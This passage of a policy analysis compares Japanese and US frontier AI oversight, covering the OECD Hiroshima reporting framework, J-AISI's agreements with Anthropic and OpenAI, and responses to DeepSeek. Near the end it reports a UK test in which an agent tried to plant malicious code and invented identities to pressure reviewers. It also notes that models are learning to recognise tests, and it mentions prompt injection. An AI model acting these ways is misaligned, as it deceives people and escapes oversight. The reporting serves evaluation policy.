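|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Act in force | No specific duty; companies must cooperate with government measures | J-AISI, on public models or with the developer's consent | Nobody | None |
| Japan, November 2026 outline | Providers of highly capable AI used in Japan, after serious harm or on demand | J-AISI, in a larger role still to be defined | No approval before release, but the state could order safety measures | For failing to report or defying an order; amounts not settled |
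| US federal government | No general duty | CAISI, by voluntary agreement | No general power over releases, but a 2026 order limited access to particular models | None specific to frontier models |
| California | Frontier developers, within 15 days or 24 hours | The developer; no state testing power | Nobody | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, within 72 hours | The developer; no state testing power | Nobody | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

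The two national governments look alike in the table, but only because neither imposes a reporting duty of its own. The Japanese proposal has more in common with the US state laws. Both focus on the most capable models, require reports of serious incidents and do not require approval before release. The Japanese working group studied California's law and the EU's, and wants its rules to be compatible with them to reduce compliance work for global companies. If the Trump administration succeeded in overturning the state laws, it would remove the US rules that most resemble those Japan is drafting.

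State laws also give Japan some information, because J-AISI staff can read the safety frameworks and model reports that developers publish to comply with California law. But the incident reports are confidential, and California plans to publish only an anonymized annual summary, so Japanese officials could not use either to find out what happened at a particular company.

### Speed, trust and the power to compel

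Japan chose light regulation partly because AI seemed to be spreading too slowly. The official outline of the Act, as translated by Japanese Law Translation, justifies a new law on the grounds that Japan was lagging in AI development and use and that many citizens were worried about AI. The upper house attached a resolution asking the government to minimise risks while also weighing the benefits of adoption, and to promote research on alignment (making AI act in line with human values and aims). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* calls the Act an "innovation-first" blueprint.

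The two reasons can call for different policies. Penalties would further discourage companies that use little AI because they fear heavy regulation, but some enforcement could reassure people who avoid AI because they doubt that anyone is in control. The second AI Basic Plan reports that Japan had fallen further behind other growing countries in AI use and private investment by 2025. The Act was in force for only part of that year, so this is not a good test of it. But the widening gap suggests that low adoption had causes other than strict AI law, which Japan did not have.

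Speed is a better argument for Japan's approach. The Cabinet replaced its first plan in less than seven months, and ministries can revise their guidelines without the Diet's approval. A law listing dangerous capabilities would have become outdated over the same period. However, the working group outlined a tougher law only three weeks after its first meeting. Passing that law and settling its thresholds will take longer, but the government could put the thresholds in rules that are easier to change.

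Developers disagree about how strictly they should be regulated. At the hearing on 11 November, Anthropic Japan called voluntary efforts insufficient and supported binding rules for frontier developers, including incident reports and a risk report every six months. It asked for a single evaluation and a single report to be accepted in every country. Google warned against rigid rules and pre-release duties, and wanted to limit reports to incidents that had done serious damage in Japan. Anthropic's position is convenient for the company, which already has to produce such documents for California, but a single report would also save Japanese officials from designing their own form.

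The strongest evidence against the existing Act is in the government working group's outline, which records that some companies did not cooperate with inquiries under Article 16. The outline does not name the companies or the inquiries, so it is unclear whether the companies were foreign. Still, the duty to cooperate had failed in at least some cases within about a year and a half of the Act taking effect. Companies with something embarrassing to hide have the most reason to refuse, and the current law does not penalize refusal.

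Indirect penalties are a sensible answer to that problem. They would leave companies free to build and sell AI but penalize them for withholding information that officials request after an accident. They would do much less to prevent the first accident, because officials need to know something about a model to ask good questions about it, and the outline would not require developers to give J-AISI access before release.

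Foreign developers would be the hardest to regulate. SB Intuitions, a Japanese AI developer, told the working group that rules that did not cover foreign services would put the burden on domestic companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have offices in Japan, so the government would be able to send them orders and, if necessary, fine them. A maximum fine of 100 million yen would not deter a company with billions of dollars in revenue, but the publicity and the loss of government contracts might.

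An order would be weaker against a developer with no staff or assets in Japan. It would be weaker still if the developer had published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because Japanese users could keep running copies outside the developer's control. Japan's problem with American companies that keep their models on their own servers is more political, because these companies could respond to an unwelcome order by delaying their next model's release in Japan. The Japanese government wants to use that model to look for security holes in its networks.

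## The Hiroshima reporting framework and the American developers that use it

Since April 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have answered the same public questions about AI risk as NTT and Fujitsu. The questions come from the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan started as G7 president in 2023. They let Japanese officials get information from American developers without ordering them to provide it, but developers can decline to take part, and nobody checks whether the answers are true.

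### From principles to a questionnaire

In December 2023 the G7's digital ministers adopted the code of conduct as part of a larger package, which also included guiding principles for everyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses advanced AI. The code is more detailed and is meant for developers. It lists 11 actions, such as identifying and reducing risks, reporting on them publicly, authenticating content and helping to develop technical standards. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution study whose co-authors include Elham Tabassi, the US AISI's original chief technology officer, traces what followed.

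At that point, outsiders had no regular way to check whether a company followed the code. In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 promised in its Trento Declaration to develop a way to monitor compliance. It gave the job to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD ran a pilot that summer and launched the reporting framework on 7 February 2025, less than three weeks after President Trump took office.

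Thirteen companies committed to the framework at its launch, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025). Seven were Japanese and six were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. All 13 filed a report that year, though Amazon did not file until the end of October.

G7 governments have also sought support outside the group. Bogen and colleagues count 57 countries and one region in the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, whose members support the process's principles. A related Partners Community includes companies and international organisations. Members don't have to file a report. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* lists Adobe and IBM as partners, for example, but neither had filed one by the end of November 2026.

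### What the OECD asks and what it checks

The first version of the questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections:

1. Risk identification and evaluation: how the company classifies risks, how it tests a system before moving it beyond development, and whether it uses outside experts.
2. Risk management and information security: what the company does about the risks it finds, and how it protects personal data, copyrighted material and unreleased model weights.
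3. Transparency: what it publishes about its systems' abilities, limits and training data.
4. Governance and incidents: how it trains staff, when it updates its policies, and with whom it shares information about incidents.
5. Content authentication: whether users can tell that they are dealing with an AI system, and whether the company labels or watermarks what the system produces.
6. Research and investment: what the company spends effort on to make AI safer and to reduce social and environmental harm.
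7. Human and global interests: what it does for AI education and the UN's development goals.

The first, second and fourth sections matter most for frontier models. Most questions across the seven sections are open-ended, with no minimum or maximum length for answers, so each company decides how much to disclose.

Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that the company is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question, and that its links work. They do not assess the substance of the answers. The company itself attests that they are accurate to the best of its knowledge.

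The OECD can remove a company from its public listing for giving inaccurate information or for acting in a way that does not match its report, but this would only take the company's name and logo off a web page. The OECD would also probably depend on someone else to discover the mismatch. For example, if a developer wrote that outside experts test every new model and then released one without such tests, it would stay on the list until a journalist or former employee revealed this.

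### Who has filed

The OECD published 19 reports in spring 2025 and had 25 by the end of the year. The totals in the table come from the OECD's list as of 30 November 2026.

| Country | Reports published in 2025 | Reports published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Others | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

The University of Tokyo (2026), announcing an event backed by J-AISI and the Cabinet Office, wrote that Japan had the most participating companies and was leading in disclosure. That was true of the first year, but in 2026 France overtook Japan with ten new filers while it held the G7 presidency. The national totals may therefore partly reflect how hard each government promotes the framework. They don't show much about frontier models. The French filers include the Paris transport operator RATP but not Mistral, France's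 best-known model developer.

By the end of November 2026, 16 of the 25 reports from 2025 had been renewed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Salesforce renewed theirs. One American report from 2026 is listed without a company name, but it is probably Google's, because Google's first report is listed the same way. Six of the nine Japanese companies, including NTT, NEC and Fujitsu, also renewed theirs.

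Amazon, SoftBank and the Japanese AI developer Preferred Networks did not submit a second report. The OECD requires companies to report at least every 12 months and may remove a company that doesn't, but SoftBank's first report was still on the OECD's page after more than 19 months. OpenAI's and Anthropic's second reports came out almost a year and a half after their first. Much of that delay was probably because the OECD was rewriting the questionnaire.

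Meta and xAI are the most important American developers that have never filed a report. No Chinese developer appears on the list either. A company can take part only if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or its AI partnership, or that has signed up to the OECD's AI recommendation, and China meets none of these conditions.

### How OpenAI and NTT answered the same questions

The OECD first asks how a company defines and classifies risks. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI answers mainly in terms of what a model can do. A model that OpenAI scores "High" for dangerous capabilities needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI can release it, and one that scores "Critical" needs them before OpenAI can develop it further.

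The telecommunications group NTT uses a common checklist to sort AI projects into three risk levels (unacceptable, high and limited), according to its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). NTT bases its definitions on the EU's AI Act and Japan's AI Guidelines for Business.

If both companies offered a chatbot that answers chemistry questions, OpenAI would mainly consider whether the model could help someone make a weapon, even if it intended the chatbot for schoolchildren. NTT would base the risk level largely on whether a customer wanted the chatbot for homework or for running a chemical plant. Each approach makes sense for the company using it, since OpenAI builds frontier models, while NTT mostly describes services that use existing models to answer questions from a customer's documents.

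Neither report contains a usable threshold. OpenAI does not explain in its report what a model would have to do to score "High", so readers have to consult its separate Preparedness Framework. NTT does not list the uses it prohibits.

OpenAI is much more specific about outside testing. It wrote that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had tried to make GPT-4o misbehave before launch. Some had access to unfinished versions for several months. OpenAI also said that the American and British AI safety institutes and two independent groups, METR and Apollo, had tested its models, but it did not list J-AISI as a tester.

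NTT wrote that it seeks outside red teaming for language models that the public uses. Its own staff check the systems it builds for particular organisations. It named no testers and gave no results.

Most of the answers in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) only direct the reader to a section of the company's website.

| | OpenAI | NTT | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
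| Length | 30 pages | 12 pages | 10 pages |
| How it classifies risk | By model capability, plus a general company risk framework | By use, in three levels | Refers to its website |
| Outside testing | More than 100 testers for one model; two government institutes; METR and Apollo | For public language models; no testers named | Refers to its website |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | Yes | Not yet | Refers to its website |

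The page counts come from the annex to the Brookings study, which also lists the longest report, Microsoft's, at 60 pages.

### What the companies had not already published

A reader who followed OpenAI closely would have learned little from these answers. OpenAI had already described the tests of GPT-4o in the model's system card, a technical document it published in August 2024, and the US government had announced its testing agreement with the company. The report was still useful because it put this material in one place, where a Japanese official could get an overview of OpenAI's procedures without searching through years of blog posts.

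NTT's report probably added more, because it disclosed gaps that companies rarely advertise. NTT had no reward scheme for people who find flaws, had not yet released its own transparency report, and kept information about its training data private. It would decide later whether outsiders should keep looking for weaknesses after a project's launch. A business customer could use these answers to decide what to ask for in a contract.

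Anthropic's April 2025 report contained very little new information and relied on links to other pages. The company has since updated one of those pages, *Voluntary Commitments*, to describe how it complies with California's 2026 frontier AI law. Readers who follow the link from the report therefore see a later policy, and can't tell from the report alone what has changed.

Bogen and colleagues found similar weaknesses across the first 24 reports. About a third relied heavily on links. Most companies did not clearly separate existing practices from planned ones, and they rarely gave figures such as error rates. Thirteen reports covered the whole company and ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, which makes comparison harder. The study also found that some developers under the most public scrutiny gave less detail than they could have.

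The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks* (2025) is a descriptive analysis of the first 20 reports. In its announcement, the OECD (2025) stressed that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to test for and reduce risks. This fairly describes what the companies wrote, but the OECD had no independent evidence that the methods worked.

The reports also show which rules companies pay attention to. Hersey (2025) noted in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'* how often companies named EU legislation as an influence on their approach. For example, NTT, a Japanese company reporting under a process that Japan began, took its definition of risk partly from European law.

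Some of the benefit of reporting is internal, so readers of the reports don't see it. *The HAIP Reporting Framework: Feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency*, an OECD blog post by outside academics, draws on interviews with 11 of the first 19 participants. Many companies valued preparing the report, which made departments agree on terms and responsibilities, as much as the result. When the researchers presented a draft scoring system in Tokyo in June 2025, several participants strongly objected because they feared that rankings would discourage companies from taking part. This is a reasonable concern for a voluntary scheme, but without any scoring a company loses little by filing a weak report.

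### The 2026 version

The OECD presented a new questionnaire, the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, at its ministerial meeting on 2 June 2026. It combines tick-boxes with written answers, which should make companies easier to compare. It indicates which questions are for model developers, companies that build applications and companies that only use AI. The OECD added questions on AI agents, such as whether the company limits the tools an agent can use and whether a person can interrupt it. It also removed the old questions about the UN's development goals.

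A new question requires companies to explain at what point they would consider a severe risk "unreasonable" unless they had adequately reduced it. A company without formal thresholds may describe its decision-making process instead, so NTT could still answer without naming one. Another question covers who has the authority to deploy a model and what evidence that person needs. Bogen and colleagues had recommended asking about this kind of authority.

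The OECD also asks whether any national institute from the International Network takes part in a company's testing. This is potentially the most useful addition for Japan, but the form only requires a yes or no. A "yes" from OpenAI could refer to CAISI, J-AISI or the British institute. The question also covers testing both before and after deployment, so a "yes" would not show whether any institute had examined an unreleased model.

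The new form does not require a company to state whether an outsider has audited its answers, although the Brookings study recommended providing more information about audits. The OECD still does not verify the content of reports, and it warns that a report does not count as compliance with any other framework, so a developer could not use its Hiroshima report to satisfy California's law.

### Whether the process can hold American developers

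The framework arguably ties American developers to a Japanese initiative whatever Washington's policy. The six American companies made their commitment after the change of president. By the end of 2026, four had renewed their reports and Google probably had too, even though the US government had renamed its safety institute and come to oppose much foreign regulation. The companies report directly to the OECD, so a change at CAISI does not interrupt the process. They also publish statements under their own names that customers, journalists and Japanese officials can quote back to them.

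Japan has tried to build on this at home. In summer 2025 J-AISI held an event on how the reports fit with the AI Promotion Act, according to its *活動(International)* ("Activities: International"). If a Japanese ministry wanted to question an American developer after an accident, it could start with the company's own account of its safeguards.

The framework does not bind companies. Amazon and SoftBank let their reports lapse with no visible consequence, and Meta and xAI have not submitted reports but can still sell their models in Japan. Participating companies can answer almost every question with a link. The Hiroshima process is also less Japanese than its name suggests, since the G7 owns the code, the OECD runs the reporting, and Italy and France led important stages of the work.

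The Hiroshima framework had not reached Meta or xAI, but their conduct suggests that law has more influence on reluctant companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that both published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, as did Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute also found that these documents sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision-making authority, so a legal duty to publish does not guarantee a good document.

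The framework works best as a routine for companies that already want to look responsible. Governments could strengthen it without passing a law. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments in the Friends Group could count a meaningful report in a company's favour when they buy AI or fund projects. If Japan did this for its government AI service, Amazon would have a commercial reason to renew its report. The Japanese government would then need to judge which reports were meaningful, a kind of assessment that the OECD avoids and that some participants in Tokyo opposed.

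Japan also needs information that no company would put in a public report, such as how easily an unreleased model can break into a power company's network. The OECD tells companies to leave out confidential and sensitive material. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed separate agreements with J-AISI, and these agreements could in principle cover such information.

### Washington's position since 2025

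The Biden administration openly supported the Hiroshima process and mentioned it in the April 2024 summit statement with Japan. The Trump administration appears to have taken no public position on the reporting framework. The United States has remained in the G7 and the OECD, where work on the framework has continued. According to the OECD, ministers and heads of delegation in its AI partnership listed wider participation in the reporting among their priorities, but this collective statement is weak evidence of American support.

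NIST, the American standards agency, has a related project called "Zero Drafts", which is meant to lead to standards for documenting AI models. Brookings included a talk on the project when it launched its study in Washington in January 2026. The standards could eventually make the companies' Hiroshima reports more consistent, but they could also give American developers a domestic format to use instead.

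The administration has little reason to oppose the framework, which costs the US government almost nothing, requires no change in American law and is voluntary for companies. CAISI is supposed to defend American companies abroad, but it is more likely to object to the penalties Japan is now drafting than to a questionnaire that most of the leading American developers have chosen to answer twice.

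## American developers' agreements with Japan's AI Safety Institute

Anthropic and OpenAI are the only leading American developers known to have signed agreements with J-AISI. Both agreements are memoranda of cooperation on how to evaluate AI models. Judging by the published summaries, neither company has promised to let J-AISI test a model before release, although both made that promise to the US government in 2024.

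### What the two memoranda promise

Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation with J-AISI on 29 October 2025, the week it opened its Tokyo office. The notice, Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025) ("Memorandum of cooperation signed with Anthropic"), gives only the title, the date and a short summary. The two sides agreed to share what they know about how companies can best evaluate a model's capabilities, limitations and risks, and to exchange views on where the technology is heading. Under these terms the companies do the evaluating, so J-AISI could carry out its side without testing Anthropic's model, Claude.

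Official descriptions of the memorandum differ on a further promise, about international tools and benchmarks. J-AISI's English summary says the memorandum supports the "exploration" of tools and benchmarks that work internationally, while its Japanese summary refers to the study of common international criteria. Japan's Cabinet Office lists the development of tools and benchmarks as one of three areas of cooperation. Development would take more staff and money than exploration, which may involve only a few meetings. The full text might settle the question, but J-AISI does not appear to have published it. Other governments do publish such texts, as the Australian Government (2026) did with its Microsoft memorandum.

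OpenAI signed a memorandum of cooperation with Japan AISI on 29 May 2026. According to Japan AISI's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026) ("Memorandum of cooperation signed with OpenAI"), the aim is "to explore opportunities for cooperation" on safety evaluation, benchmarking and cybersecurity. The two sides will discuss safety in particular industries and share what they know about evaluation methods. The memorandum is vaguer than Anthropic's, but it adds cybersecurity, which had become more urgent since Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview that April.

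Neither memorandum has had much visible effect. J-AISI's annual report of March 2026 records the signing with Anthropic but no shared benchmark, joint paper or test. The report also says that Japan still needed to explore working with companies on safety assessments, which suggests that the memorandum, then five months old, had not yet led to such work. It mentions no test of an unreleased American model. OpenAI's 2025 Hiroshima filing named the American and British institutes as testers, but not J-AISI. The OpenAI memorandum was only six months old in early December 2026, so it is too early to call it a failure.

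J-AISI has announced no similar memorandum with Google or Microsoft. Its one reported exchange with Microsoft was about certification. Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools* describes a Google programme for other Japanese organisations. Government agencies, financial institutions and infrastructure operators would get early use of a frontier model called Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber and a tool that helps find and repair flaws in code. They would have access as customers, so a bank could learn whether the model finds flaws in the bank's software. A safety tester would also want to know what the model would do for a criminal.

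### Access for other testers

The same companies have given the US government much more. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under which CAISI will evaluate models before deployment. The government also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit CAISI's new mission. Microsoft's tests will check for unexpected behaviour, ways to misuse the system and ways it can fail, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. The Japanese technology site XenoSpectrum reports that developers give CAISI models whose safety controls they have removed.

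In Britain, Google DeepMind agreed in December 2025 to share proprietary models, data and ideas with the AI Security Institute and to publish joint reports (Google DeepMind, 2025). The institute has also tested Anthropic's models. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found continued improvement in exercises where a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system, and significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. A Japanese power company would find these results more useful than a general account of how Anthropic runs its tests.

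British access still depends on the companies. Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). Later in September, Ross Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute might not receive OpenAI's new models either. According to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*, Britain's AI minister then confirmed that early access would continue, after reports that the White House had restricted it.

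Australia and South Korea are fairer comparisons for Japan than Britain is, because their institutes are smaller and newer than Britain's. GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to share findings on new capabilities and risks with Australia's institute and to take part in joint safety and security evaluations. The article says this mirrors Anthropic's arrangement with Japan, but J-AISI's summary does not mention joint evaluations, so either the full text of the Japanese agreement includes them or the comparison is loose. Digital Watch's *Anthropic and South Korea partner on AI safety and cybersecurity* reports that Anthropic's terms in South Korea include safety evaluations in Korean with the national institute and information on AI-enabled cyber threats.

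The most generous terms went to METR, a private, independent evaluator. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic also provided computers and office space, and it cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* ("Anthropic gives six METR staff employee-like access, with no veto over risk analysis").

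| Tester | Developer | What the announced terms include | Testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-AISI | Anthropic | Exchange on evaluation methods; work on tools and benchmarks | Not mentioned |
| J-AISI | OpenAI | Exchange on evaluation, benchmarks and cybersecurity | Not mentioned |
| US institute, 2024 terms | Anthropic, OpenAI | Access to major new models; joint research | Yes |
| CAISI | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Evaluations and research on frontier models | Yes |
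| UK institute | Google DeepMind | Access to proprietary models, data and ideas; joint reports | Timing not specified |
| Australian institute | Anthropic | Findings on new capabilities; joint evaluations | Timing not specified |
| South Korean institute | Anthropic | Safety evaluations in Korean; cyber threat information | Timing not specified |
| METR | Anthropic | Internal tools and systems | Continuing internal access |

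### J-AISI's guides and test software

J-AISI has focused mostly on helping Japanese companies test their own systems. In March 2025 it extended its evaluation guide to multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text. It also tried its red-teaming method on a prototype system and added the detailed procedures and reports to its red-teaming guide so that companies could repeat the steps.

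Companies still found it hard to turn this advice into tests, because choosing test items and assembling data took specialist knowledge and much trial and error. J-AISI therefore built its free evaluation software around the two guides and included datasets. For example, a company with a customer service chatbot can start from J-AISI's questions and add its own about refunds or personal data.

J-AISI has also published a catalogue of known attacks on AI systems, drawn from academic papers, and an approach to handling AI incidents. Since October 2025, it has led a project to build Japanese safety benchmarks, in which subcommittees prepare sample data.

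The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), one of J-AISI's partner bodies, is developing a more automated platform that repeatedly checks generative AI with borderline questions. NICT, the AI developer Preferred Networks and the internet company Sakura Internet aim to start operating it in the next fiscal year, according to 日本時事新聞's *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す NICT・PFN・さくら* (2026) ("Platform to keep checking generative AI with borderline questions"). The platform could show whether a model's answers get worse after an update, but finding out whether an agent can break into a hospital network requires a different kind of test.

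### What a tester needs before release

Testers need time above all. In a cybersecurity evaluation that began in July 2026, the British institute ran several models a total of 122 times on two kinds of simulated network. Testers also have to search the logs for faults in the test itself, as they did in the International Network's agent exercise. If J-AISI received a model three days before release, it might get scores but have no time to interpret them. Neither J-AISI summary mentions a testing period.

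The tester also needs a version of the model without some of its safeguards. Developers often add a safety classifier, a separate program that blocks dangerous requests and answers. If the classifier blocks a request for attack code, the tester learns that the safeguard worked that time, but not what the model could do for someone who got past it. The British institute switched the classifiers off for its July tests. J-AISI's memoranda, as summarised, do not provide for testing without them.

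Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI, wants evaluators to have access to checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, so that they can compare them and find out when worrying behaviour began. Сизов (2026) retells Gleave's comments to TechCrunch in *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки* ("Anthropic and OpenAI want to embed safety evaluators"). Models are getting better at recognising tests, so a finished model may behave well during an evaluation despite a problem that was visible during training. Evaluators would also like to check companies' claims against transcripts and logs.

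Tests need secure computing because they can harm outsiders. Agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 British runs, according to 吕 (2026), *英国AI安全机构披露：Anthropic与OpenAI模型在安全测试中失控* ("UK AI safety body reveals that Anthropic and OpenAI models got out of control in safety tests"). One agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project. It researched the project's reviewers and invented several identities to press them to accept the code, until a reviewer spotted the malicious code and rejected it. The British institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and it concluded that its test design had contributed to the unauthorised actions.

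An accident like this at an institute with about 200 staff is a warning to smaller ones. As of March 2026, J-AISI had not started building its planned facility for independent evaluations. Its free software does not replace such a facility because, although a company can run a chatbot test on an ordinary computer, testing an agent that looks for ways into networks requires strict isolation.

Finally, some of the staff need government security clearance to handle secret information. A successful test may produce a working attack on software that hospitals still use, and testers who assess whether a model can help with nuclear weapons may need classified knowledge to tell whether an answer is right. CAISI can draw on specialists at American security agencies. Japan also has suitable people in government, since the bodies that support J-AISI include the National Security Secretariat, the National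 Cybersecurity Office and the Ministry of Defense. But J-AISI's annual report does not include the number of cleared staff, and the organisations behind the institute still handle information under different rules.

J-AISI meets at most part of the last of these four requirements. One reason is its small budget. According to a table from Japan's Cabinet Office, J-AISI has 31 staff, including people who also hold posts at IPA or RIKEN, and received 380 million yen from the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget. The same table lists about 20 billion yen in initial funding for the British institute, roughly 50 times as much, though the two sums may cover different periods. In a January 2026 plan published by the Cabinet Office, METI described J-AISI's staffing and budget as weak and its safety and security functions as insufficient.

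The government wants to change this, though its target is unclear. The first AI Basic Plan would double the staff to about 60, but according to JD Supra's *Post Election Japan*, the prime minister has indicated a size closer to Britain's, at around 200. J-AISI is meanwhile learning from institutes nearer its own size. In October 2026 it held its first joint technical workshop with its South Korean counterpart, a two-day meeting of about 30 people at which the Koreans presented their work on multimodal red teaming (春夏冬, 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* ["Japanese and Korean AI safety bodies hold first joint technical meeting"]).

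### Why companies sign and what Japan could gain

For Anthropic, the memorandum was part of entering the Japanese market. In the week of the signing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Prime Minister Takaichi, members of the governing party's digital committee and customers. Amodei called Japan "a vital hub for growing our business" in Anthropic's post announcing its office there. Takaichi thanked him for cooperating with J-AISI and on government use of AI, and for supporting start-ups. She also hoped for further investment, such as a development base in Japan. Anthropic later combined a new office with a safety agreement in Seoul too.

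Signing also gives a company some influence over official guidance. J-AISI writes evaluation guides, builds benchmarks and helps METI update the AI Guidelines for Business. If a Japanese benchmark resembles the tests a developer already runs, the developer saves work and can present good results sooner. This influence is not necessarily improper, because the leading developers know a great deal about testing frontier models. Anthropic also has inside knowledge of how a government tester works, because it hired Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director.

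J-AISI risks learning to judge models mainly by methods their makers prefer. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports wider doubts about evaluators' independence and the state of the science. J-AISI could reduce the risk by publishing the memoranda and recording which developers contributed to each benchmark. Neither step would require a company to reveal anything about an unreleased model.

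Cybersecurity information is probably the most immediate benefit for Japan. The Cabinet Office slides on Anthropic's memorandum summarise the company's November 2025 account of a spying campaign in which AI did all but 10–20% of the work. Anthropic had published that account, so Japan could read it without a memorandum. A private warning before publication would be more useful, especially if it named the software under attack. By November 2026 the Japanese government was planning to ask American AI companies for early data on software flaws, according to iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data*. The dialogue on cybersecurity in the OpenAI memorandum could be one way to get such data.

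J-AISI's lack of capacity only partly explains its weak terms. A developer has good reason not to give a model without safeguards to an institute that has no secure place to run it. But the Australian and South Korean terms include evaluations, and testing a model with its safeguards on is much less demanding. J-AISI could ask Anthropic and OpenAI for a short period before each release to test the model's safeguards in Japanese. It already has translated prompts and experienced graders from the network's second exercise, in which one model was much easier to attack in Japanese than in English. A developer with customers in Tokyo would want to know about such a weakness before release.

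## How the two governments responded to Chinese models after DeepSeek

J-AISI needs an American developer's permission to examine a model before release. Any government with enough computing power can download and test most of the leading Chinese models without permission once they are released, because their developers publish the weights. CAISI has tested Chinese models this way repeatedly since 2025. The first Japanese warnings about Chinese AI, however, were about where users' data went.

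In January 2025, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. Its quality and low reported cost alarmed investors, and the American chip maker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value in a single trading session, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026).

The risks of R1 depend on how someone uses it. If staff at the Osaka company that checks insurance claims paste claims into DeepSeek's app, policyholders' details go to servers in China. The details stay in Osaka if the company's engineers download the weights and run the model on its own computers. The downloaded model could still follow a malicious instruction hidden in a claim, or give a slanted answer about Taiwan.

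### Japan's notices to users and ministries

According to Asia Business Daily's *Taiwan Followed by Japan Issues Deepfake Warning*, Japan's digital minister, Masaaki Taira, said in Okinawa on 1 February 2025 that the issue with DeepSeek was whether the service properly protected personal information. The government asked officials not to use it for the time being. Taiwan and Italy had already restricted it.

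Two days later the Personal Information Protection Commission, the privacy regulator, published a short notice, which Hiroshima University's *Notice Concerning Generated AI such as DeepSeek, etc* reproduces in English. The commission said that DeepSeek's privacy policy was available only in Chinese and English. It told users that, according to the policy, DeepSeek stores their data on servers in China and Chinese law applies to the data. The commission based this warning on the policy, without testing the model, and did not ban DeepSeek.

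On 6 February the secretariat of the Japanese government's digital council wrote to ministries and agencies, telling them to recognise the risks of DeepSeek and to ask the national cybersecurity centre and the Digital Agency for advice before deciding whether to use it. The chief cabinet secretary, Yoshimasa Hayashi, said the letter was meant to ensure everyone followed existing policy, according to an NHK report copied in *Japanese government agencies warned about generative AI developed by China's Deepseek* (2025).

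That policy was older than DeepSeek's breakthrough. The Digital Agency's *ChatGPT等の生成AIの業務利用に関する申合せ（第2.1版）* (2025) ("Agreement on the use of generative AI such as ChatGPT at work") records that ministries agreed common rules for ChatGPT and similar services in May 2023. In April 2025 the agency gave ministries a model set of staff rules, *〇〇省 生成AIシステム利活用ルール（ひな形 Ver1.0）* (2025) ("Rules for using generative AI systems, template"). Under these rules, officials should not normally enter confidential information into any AI service that the public can use by accepting standard terms. They need permission to use such a service even for work that involves no confidential information. The agency also warns that local law applies to servers abroad, and that the local government could censor or seize the data on them.

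The template refers staff to the DeepSeek letter, but its own restrictions apply equally to an American chatbot with servers in California.

In June 2026 the Japanese government revised its guideline on buying and using generative AI. Each ministry's chief AI officer decides whether a project is high-risk, using three criteria: how much harm a wrong answer could do, who will use the system, and whether an official checks its output. A system that answers emails without anyone checking the replies counts as high-risk, while a search tool that guides citizens to the right application form does not. None of the criteria depends on which country the model comes from.

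Ministries report likely high-risk projects to an advisory board, and J-AISI contributes to the board's membership and secretariat. J-AISI could therefore advise on a risky service built on a Chinese model if a ministry proposed one, but the chief AI officer would make the final decision on its risk level. The guideline doesn't cover systems that handle state secrets or sensitive security information.

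### American bans

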